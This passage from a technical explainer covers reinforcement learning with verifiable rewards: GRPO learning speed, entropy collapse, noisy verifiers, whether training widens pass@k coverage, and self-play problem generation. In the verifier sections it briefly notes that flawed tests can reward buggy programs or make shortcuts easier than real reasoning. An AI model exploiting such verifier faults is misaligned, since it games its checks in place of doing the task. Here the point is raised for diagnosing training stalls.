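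Larger groups produce fewer wasted ones, but learning still slows down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast the pass rate on one problem changes under GRPO with a perfect verifier:

speed ∝ ( p(1 − p) )^(3/2)

The pass rate on a problem rises fastest when it is at 50%. At a pass rate of 90%, it rises at 22% of that maximum speed, and at 99%, at 0.8% of it. Late in training, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps cuts it to a quarter. Once the failure rate is below 1%, this improves the pass rate by less than one percentage point.

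The advantage formula can give more weight to hard problems. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A single success among 16 attempts then gets an advantage of 15 rather than 3.9, while a single failure gets −1 rather than −3.9. A group with no successes still provides no signal.

Developers can also replace the wasted groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, discards groups whose attempts all get the same result and samples more problems until the batch is full of informative groups. This takes more sampling as the policy improves. With 16 attempts per problem, DAPO must sample about 1.2 groups on average to get one useful group at a pass rate of 90%, and 6.7 at 99%. Resampling postpones the stall but adds no new problems to the training set. The filter in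 ScaleRL, which drops problems the policy has nearly mastered, has the same limit.

New problems of the right difficulty can restore the signal. Washbourne and colleagues trained their model on 400 programs that generate puzzles at adjustable difficulty. They set each program to a level where the model succeeded about half the time, then raised the level when the pass rate exceeded 70% and lowered it when every attempt failed. The model solved some kinds of puzzle beyond level 100 but rarely solved others even at level 0, so an adjustable generator does not guarantee a useful range of difficulty.

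### Why entropy falls

Entropy falls when training makes an already likely choice more likely. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, so the entropy is 0.50. If an update raises the likely token to 90%, entropy falls to 0.33. If it raises the unlikely token to 30% instead, entropy rises to 0.61.

More generally, if an update raises a token's probability p by a small amount δ,

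change in entropy ≈ −δ · ( log p − average log probability of the alternatives )

The average weights each alternative by its share of the probability lost. Entropy falls if the rewarded token was more likely than this average. This is the usual case, because the policy mostly samples high-probability tokens. Penalising a likely token makes δ negative and raises entropy. Li, Wang and colleagues prove this relationship for single tokens and for whole responses in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026).

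GRPO can lower a model's entropy even though its advantages add up to zero within each group. When Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its correct attempts were consistently more probable than its incorrect ones, so rewarding the correct attempts lowered entropy by more than penalising the incorrect ones raised it. As accuracy improves, there are also fewer incorrect attempts to penalise.

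Entropy can fall even when several solutions are equally good. Rad and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the correct approach that starts out most probable gradually replaces the other correct ones.

### A maximum score at zero entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple equation to the relationship between the test score R and the entropy H:

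R = −a · e^H + b

Here a and b are positive constants estimated from the run. Entropy cannot fall below zero, and e^0 is 1, so the highest possible score is b − a. At entropy H, the score can still rise by a(e^H − 1).

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.6. The score is 0.418 at an entropy of 0.6, 0.478 at 0.2 and 0.5 at zero. When entropy has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, the run has made 73% of the available gain, and further training can add at most 0.022. If the equation holds, developers can estimate the ceiling long before a run reaches it.

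In Li and colleagues' longest comparison, the standard GRPO run's scores improved over the first 100,000 training samples, then barely changed as entropy collapsed.

But the equation does not hold across recipes. Li and colleagues also trained a model while slowly lowering its entropy on a fixed schedule. A quarter of the way through, with the entropy target still around 0.5, this model scored higher than the standard one. If one equation covered both runs, it would have scored lower, because it had more entropy left. The maximum b − a therefore applies only to a single recipe, much as a fitted asymptote applies to one recipe and dataset.

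Other evidence suggests that entropy alone does not determine the score. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, large and small batches lost entropy at almost the same rate but performed differently on outside tests. Washbourne and colleagues dispute that reinforcement learning merely uses up the starting model's entropy, because pass@k stayed level or rose during their training. They give no figures for this, and whether coverage usually narrows is a separate question.

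### What the entropy remedies gain

The usual clipping rule lets unlikely tokens gain little probability in each update. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so rare tokens can gain probability faster. Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, instead leaves some of the tokens that would reduce entropy most out of the update.

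Li and colleagues compared both methods with their own, Entrocraft. Before each update, Entrocraft checks the batch's entropy against a target range. If entropy is too low, it discards the attempts with positive advantages. If entropy is too high, it discards those with negative advantages. The target range starts at 0.6 to 0.7 and falls linearly to 0.1 to 0.2.

The table shows the average accuracy of single attempts on two mathematics tests after 100,000 and 400,000 training samples. All runs started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

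| Method | MATH-500, 100,000 | MATH-500, 400,000 | AIME 2025, 100,000 | AIME 2025, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| With asymmetric clipping | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| With Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| With Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

Asymmetric clipping made little difference early on, but the model trained with it kept improving after standard GRPO had stalled. Entrocraft was ahead of both at every stage. Clip-Cov reached 79.7% on MATH-500 after 300,000 samples, then lost 2.2 points when entropy rose out of control. The training set contained about 440,000 questions, so repeated problems probably didn't cause GRPO to stall.

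These gains are modest. Entrocraft's 6.8-point lead over GRPO on AIME amounts to about two problems. In a separate comparison using 100,000 questions, Entrocraft reached 79.0% on MATH, so four times as much data added about one point. Its average gain over three tests was about 6 points with GRPO but 2.4 with GSPO, another training algorithm.

When Li and colleagues kept the entropy target high, at 0.5, for the whole run, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples and scores fell. Most attempts were correct by then, so each adjustment to raise entropy relied on few failures. Lowering the target over time makes these adjustments less frequent, but it leaves little entropy at the end of the run, so a longer run would need a slower schedule from the start.

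A more selective approach protects particular tokens. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When an attempt containing one of these words fails, GRPO lowers the word's probability along with that of every other token in the attempt. Over time, the model almost stops using these words in places where they were unlikely but possible.

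Simply rewarding high entropy encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" in the middle of mathematical reasoning, and training collapsed sooner than it did with standard GRPO.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty only where three conditions hold:

- The token's probability is among the lowest in the batch (the bottom 1% for their 14-billion-parameter model).
- The token is still at least plausible, with more than 2% of the probability of the most likely token at that position.
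- The token belongs to an attempt with a negative advantage.

The penalty discourages the policy from pushing the probabilities of plausible tokens towards zero. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics tests, which Huang and colleagues report as a 2.66% improvement on earlier methods. A separate 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours.

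Huang and colleagues trained the competing methods until their scores levelled off or collapsed, so the improvement is not just faster early learning. Asymmetric clipping and Entrocraft also reached higher scores than GRPO did after it had stalled. Resampling, by contrast, only makes better use of the problems that still provide signal. None of these experiments measured an asymptote for the improved methods, so they can't show whether the higher scores would soon level off.

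### When the verifier makes mistakes

Differences between attempts are useful only if they reflect real differences in quality. A verifier can accept a wrong answer, for example because the unit tests miss an error, or reject a right one. Rad and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a J of 0, so its verdicts contain no information about whether an answer is right.

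In GRPO, the average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training raises accuracy if J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier, and lowers it if J is negative.

If the model solves a problem half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then J is 0.7 and the verifier accepts 55% of all attempts. σ is therefore √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.497. An accepted attempt gets an advantage of +0.90 and a rejected one gets −1.11. Right answers get an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 1.11, or about +0.70, and wrong answers average −0.70. With a perfect verifier the averages would be +1 and −1, so the model learns from this problem about 70% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

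Now suppose the verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which makes J −0.1. It still accepts 55% of all attempts, so the initial training reward is the same. But right answers now get an average advantage of −0.10 and wrong ones +0.10, so more training makes the model worse.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the verdicts. The model's initial accuracy was about 12.8%. The table gives the average of five runs for each setting after 1,410 steps.

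| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. With J at 0.3, rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. The formula predicts the same for hard problems, because rewards vary less when the verifier accepts very few attempts, which lowers σ and raises J/σ. At a pass rate of 13%, J/σ is about 1.6 when the errors are all false rejections and 0.7 when they are all false acceptances. On problems that the model solves almost every time, the formula predicts that false acceptances do less harm.

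Rad and colleagues predict that verifier noise changes only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy, as long as J stays positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and the noisy ones were still behind when they ended. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A noisier verifier weakens that pull, so it also lowers the final accuracy.

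Real verifiers also make systematic mistakes, which are harder to handle than random ones. A test suite that misses a particular bug will accept every program that contains it. Training can make such programs more common, which raises the false-positive rate, so J may fall during a run even if the tests stay the same.

### Finding the cause of a stall

Washbourne and colleagues could usually trace a plateau to one of three causes: the problems were too easy, they were practically impossible within the allowed output length, or a fault in the verifier or the data made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. This judgment comes from experience at Zyphra, which built the model, not from a controlled experiment. But it fits the arithmetic of GRPO, and developers can check for each cause in records they already have.

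If most groups are entirely correct, the run needs harder problems. If most are entirely wrong, it may need easier problems, longer outputs or more attempts per problem. The average training reward may not show how many groups are all correct or all wrong. It is the same when half the problems have a pass rate of 100% and half have 0% as when every problem has a pass rate of 50%, but only the second set provides any signal.

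If groups still contain both accepted and rejected attempts, developers can inspect a sample of the verifier's verdicts. Small verifier error rates matter much more when a model is nearly always right. Suppose the model solves 99% of its problems and the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. About two thirds of the rejected attempts, which training penalizes, are then correct. In that case, replacing the verifier may help more than further training.

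The numerical mismatch between generation and updating, which Khatri and colleagues reduced with higher precision, can also look like a plateau. Washbourne and colleagues' model sends each token through one of several groups of parameters, called experts, and the mismatch sometimes sent a token to a different expert during the update than during generation. Reusing the expert choices recorded during generation kept training stable at higher learning rates.

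How quickly the training reward levels off near its maximum is informative. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) define saturation as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its highest value. They used GRPO to train several models on only eight mathematics problems each, chosen from those the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

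| Model | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on harder science problems by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion parameters | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

The two Qwen models gained at most 1.5 more points on MATH-500 after saturation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that slow saturation predicts better generalisation, while a model that saturates quickly has mostly memorised the training answers. This pattern does not hold between the two Qwen models, since the general one saturated earlier than the mathematical one but gained slightly more. The models had also been trained differently beforehand, so some of the gap between Qwen and Llama may have other causes.

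The Llama model saturated early even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so low variety did not explain the saturation. In many of its correct answers, however, the written reasoning did not support the result. The model also fitted wrong labels almost as easily as right ones. Replacing half the correct answers in a larger mathematics set with common mistakes hurt Llama's test scores, while the Qwen models still improved with 70% of the labels wrong.

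Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of the Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, before applying reinforcement learning. The training reward now took longer to saturate, and the model improved on outside tests even after reinforcement learning on just eight problems. When the earlier training used the same text and problems but included only the final solutions, reinforcement learning on the eight problems brought no comparable improvement.

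## Whether RLVR adds abilities the base model lacked

GRPO gets no training signal from problems on which every attempt fails, so RLVR may only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, rather than enable it to solve new ones. Because pass@1 rises in either case, researchers give the model hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem before and after training and compare coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once.

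### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on six tests ranging from grade-school questions to competition problems. They also ran tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images. On the mathematics tests, each model made 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

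The RLVR-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

In a separate run, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

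| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the last 300 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by about 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4.

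An example with two problems shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0.1%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving B at least once (1 − 0.98^256), while the trained model has a 22.6% chance (1 − 0.999^256).

| Attempts | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
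|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 100% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 48% | 74% | 100% | 3% | 52% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 22.6% | 61% |

The trained model solves more with up to eight attempts, and the base model solves more with nine or more. At 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve A too, so the only difference left is the trained model's loss on B. Interference between skills, as in the video games, can cause such a loss. If training on A rewards algebra but B requires a search through all the cases, the model learns to use algebra more often and so searches less often.

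### The case for reweighting

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR shifts probability towards correct answers the base model could already give. Their lists of solved problems support this. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not.

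They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own solutions. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and doesn't show how often the base model would have completed a correct solution.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling the trained model more randomly did not fully restore the lost coverage, so lower entropy explained only part of the loss.

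Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise coverage. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect an expansion. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison, using one base model and one set of problems. Supervised training on worked solutions did not reduce overall coverage on any of six mathematics tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised training, but with 256 attempts it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. Unlike a verifier, which only marks the model's own attempts, worked solutions can show a model steps it would not have found.

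Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would change it. In their conference slides, they report the same pattern in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a mid-2025 model they describe as close to the frontier.

### Tasks on which coverage grew

The main counter-evidence comes from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). It showed that prolonged training can reach new kinds of solution, as *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recounts. *ProRL* started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To maintain variety over a long run, it used asymmetric clipping, resampled uninformative groups, and periodically reset the KL penalty's reference policy.

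Wu and colleagues, who include four of the ProRL researchers, compared the ProRL models with their starting model, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. Coverage grew on three kinds of generated puzzle: one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a planning task called BoxNet, and colouring graphs with 20 points. It fell on counting animals' legs, working out family relationships, and evaluating powers. In leg counting, the ProRL model led the starting model 28% to 4% with one attempt, but trailed it 30% to 40% with 1,024 attempts.

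Across all their tests, every trained model in the next table lost more questions than it gained.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL version 2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
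| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues, whose Qwen3 scaling curves were discussed earlier, found a similar split between mathematics and other tasks. After training on mathematics, their 14-billion-parameter model usually had higher pass@1 but lower pass@1,024 on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, which is not a mathematics test, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. A Gemma model trained on the same problems also gained coverage on BoxNet, although its pass@1 fell.

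Both studies suggest that coverage grows most easily where the base model rarely succeeds. Coverage can grow there without the model learning a new strategy. For example, if a base model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training makes that strategy a hundred times more common, the chance rises to almost 100%.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with the simplified model of strategy choice they used to derive their scaling formulas. Training favours the strategies that worked on the training problems most similar to the new one. Coverage grows if one of these strategies works on the new problem but was rarely used before training. If none of them works, the model can no longer solve a problem it could solve before. The same process can therefore raise coverage in BoxNet and lower it in mathematics.

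Yao and colleagues argue that the length of training also matters. In their analysis, an update pushes an option up or down roughly in proportion to

probability of the option × ( its average reward − average reward of all options )

Suppose the policy chooses among three approaches: a failing one 50% of the time, a decent one 49% of the time, and a perfect one 1% of the time. The decent approach succeeds in 60% of attempts. The push on it is about 0.145, twenty times the push on the perfect one. Once the failing approach has disappeared and the decent one has reached 99%, the average reward is 0.604. The decent approach is now slightly below average, so it shrinks while the perfect one grows. Coverage would then narrow early in training and widen later.

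Measured runs do not generally follow this order. Wu and colleagues found that coverage of two mathematics tests rose partway through training but ended below its starting level. A rare approach may disappear before training reinforces it. An approach with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt shows up in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, but one with a 0.01% chance shows up in only about one group in 600. This may be why ProRL needed special measures to preserve variety.

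### Gains hidden by larger losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its total coverage falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The base model failed to solve 265 of 976 held-out problems in 256 attempts each. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these 265. By the end of training it solved only 38, and it could no longer solve 152 problems that the base model could.

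The later passes brought almost no benefit. On two of the tests, pass@1 rose from 37.3% after five passes to 37.7% after twenty, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers call this overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost always solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it still concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. Coverage can grow much only on problems the model fails in all eight attempts.

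Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where every sampled attempt had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Standard GRPO ignores these problems, so the researchers gave each failed attempt a fixed penalty, which lowers the probability of wrong answers and raises the probability of everything else the model might write.

Some of the gain may come from problems that the model could already solve occasionally but that ordinary training would have neglected. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it will still fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems that were impossible for it before training.

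The team then developed a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage. On three tests, its pass@256 matched the base model's or exceeded it by up to 0.4 points. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The lead over the base model amounts to three problems in a single run. Pass@1 was slightly lower than with GRPO. The experiment is good evidence that a better training method can avoid the loss of coverage, but much weaker evidence that it can expand coverage beyond the base model's.

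### Adding a few worked solutions

Penalising wrong answers gives no hint of what a right one looks like. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore supplied some worked solutions. Each of their three rounds had these steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, which sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
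2. A teacher provides solutions to ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that lie just beyond its reach, and the model learns from them by supervised training.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems that includes difficult ones but still brings some successes.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models on three mathematics tests, across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counted across all five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base versions had solved, whereas Chen and colleagues found more losses than gains.

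This method combines distillation with reinforcement learning because it uses the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues compared their models only with the base models and ordinary RLVR, so the results don't show how much the solutions alone would have achieved. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that such combinations typically beat GRPO alone, and interprets this as a sign that RLVR mostly selects among things a model has already learned.

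The base models' scores were also surprisingly low. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 17.7% of MATH-500 in one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model. Differences in prompts, length limits or answer checking could explain this. If the base models lost marks for unfinished or badly formatted answers, some of the apparent gain in ability may come from finishing and formatting answers better.

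### New strategies or rare ones

Pass@k measures whether a model solved a problem, not how. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the strategies their Qwen3 model used before and after training on mathematics. They collected 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions from six tests, then used a language model to describe and group the strategies. For example, a direct calculation and a search through all cases counted as different strategies.

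The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's responses to the same question. On one programming question about finding nearby patterns, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to search.

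A strategy can be missing from 16 responses because it is uncommon. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, it will be absent from 16 responses 44% of the time. At 1%, it will be absent 85% of the time. Even one it uses in a sixth of responses has about a 5% chance of not appearing. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the share of new strategies would point to a change only if it were well above the share in that second set.

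The base model had used binary search on another programming question in the same comparison, so that method was not new to the model either. RLVR changed when the model used it, which can matter a great deal in practice but is different from inventing a method.

### Reliable steps and combined skills

Reweighting can still make previously unreachable problems solvable if their solutions are long. If a solution takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the chance of success is p^n.

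| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | less than one in a billion |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need more than a billion attempts on average to complete 200 steps, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would need about seven. The less reliable model could already perform every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown that it could solve the problem.

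Combining skills works the same way. If a problem requires choosing the right known skill at six points, and the model makes each choice correctly 10% of the time, it will find the whole combination about once in a million attempts. Raising each choice to 60% raises the success rate for the whole combination to about 5%. Training on shorter combinations could produce this improvement, provided that what the model learns carries over to longer ones.

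Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that models might progressively learn and combine skills if they train on sufficiently varied data. Citing Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), they recommend training on problems at the edge of a model's abilities. The arithmetic shows that sharpening and new abilities are compatible, but it assumes errors are independent and the model never corrects them. It also can't show that training on solvable problems makes each step more reliable on unsolved ones. The tests on which the base models overtook their trained versions mostly have solutions short enough to find by repeated sampling, so these tests may miss this kind of gain.

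### What pass@k can establish

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve a problem 64% of the time in 1,024 attempts and almost always in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but the possibility of lucky answers makes results at very large numbers of attempts hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, ProRL's starting model scored 93.3% and the trained model 83.3%. The difference is three problems, and lucky answers could account for some of them.

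Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On a grade-school test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions by the base model for five of six problems and by the trained model for four of six, though these samples are tiny. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which is more convincing evidence because a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

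Finite sampling also can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. Chen and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce an apparent gain. If a problem's true success rate has not changed and the two evaluations produce one success between them, that success falls in the later one half the time. With five successes, all five fall in the later one only 3% of the time.

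By the end of training, the model had gained 38 problems, but it solved only three of them five or more times. It had lost 152 problems, 32 of which it had solved at least five times before training. The evidence for the losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gains, although chance could still produce a few such cases among hundreds of problems.

Contamination can also distort the comparison. If the base model saw a test problem during pretraining, it may occasionally recall the answer, which would raise its coverage without showing any ability to reason. A drop in coverage after training might then reflect lost recall instead of lost reasoning ability. This is a concern for published competition problems, but much less so for new puzzles generated by a program. Coverage also fell on some of those puzzles, so contamination can't explain all the losses.

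Whether a one-in-a-thousand success counts as an ability depends partly on whether someone can recognise the correct answer. A user with a reliable verifier has a 63% chance of finding a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but a user without one can't reliably pick it out from hundreds of wrong answers. On a hard graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised success in one attempt from 12% to 96%, while the base model and the ProRL model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Coverage at 2,048 attempts was unchanged, but the ProRL model is far more capable for a user who can make only one attempt.

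The effect of further training also depends on how rarely the model succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a group of 16 attempts will include a correct solution about 1.6% of the time, often enough for a long run to find and reinforce it. If the chance is one in a billion, a correct solution will almost never appear, so the model has to learn from worked solutions or train on easier problems first.

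## Language models that write their own problems

A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem may still learn from easier ones, which it can write itself. In language-model self-play, a Proposer writes problems and a Solver tries to solve them. Both usually start as copies of the same model. As the Solver gets stronger, the Proposer can write harder problems, so the design sets no fixed limit on improvement. In most experiments so far, however, the gains have stopped within about five rounds.

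### A reward for middling difficulty

In the first half of each round, the Solver stays fixed while the Proposer writes questions. The Solver attempts each question several times, and the results determine the Proposer's reward. This reward favours questions of middling difficulty, since GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures. In the second half, the Proposer stays fixed and the Solver trains on its questions.

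R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a typical example. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give its reward for a question as

reward = min(s, 1 − s) − λ · (share of the batch with similar wording)

Here s is the share of the Solver's attempts that end in the most common answer, and λ is the weight of the repetition penalty. The first term is highest, at 0.5, when five of ten attempts agree, and falls to 0.1 when nine agree.

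*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider target. Its Proposer writes requests, such as booking a flight and a hotel, that the Solver must answer by calling software tools with the right arguments. A request earns the full difficulty reward of 1 if two to six of eight attempts (25% to 75%) succeed. Outside this range the reward falls gradually, to 0.58 for one or seven successes and 0.11 for eight, and it is zero if every attempt fails. Replacing the gradual fall with a sharp cutoff lowered the Solver's final accuracy by 3.7 points, and removing the difficulty reward lowered it by 4.3.

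### Checking answers by code or by vote

The Solver also needs a way to check its answers to the new questions. Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses programming tasks and checks answers by running code. R-Zero uses mathematics questions and treats the answer the Solver gives most often as correct. Li and colleagues compared the two methods by average score on seven mathematics tests.

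| Starting model | Before self-play | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.7 |

R-Zero gained more, but it practised on mathematics while Absolute Zero practised on code, so the difference doesn't show that voting is the better check. On the 2025 AIME, however, the smaller model improved from about 6% to 10% with Absolute Zero and fell to 4% with R-Zero.

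As in other self-graded training, voting measures agreement rather than accuracy, and here that also distorts the Proposer's reward. If a question is ambiguous and half of the attempts settle on one reading, the question gets the full difficulty reward, and the Solver trains towards that reading as if it were correct. Running code avoids these wrong labels, but only for problems whose answers code can check.

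### How many rounds the gains last

The next table shows scores for two methods over repeated rounds. Each score is an average over several mathematics tests. The tests differ between the two methods, so their scores are not comparable.

| Method and model | Start | Best score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 (round 3) | 42.9 (round 5) |
| EvoCoT, Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 63.6 | 66.7 (round 2) | 65.8 (round 3) |
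| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.2 | 53.5 (round 2) | 52.9 (round 3) |
| EvoCoT, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5 | 20.4 (round 2) | 19.3 (round 3) |

By round 5, R-Zero had lost almost everything it had gained.

*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model create easier versions of existing problems that it cannot solve, rather than invent new ones. The model receives a problem with its known answer and writes reasoning that connects the two. Training starts with all of this reasoning visible and then removes one step at a time from the end, until the model has to solve the problem alone.

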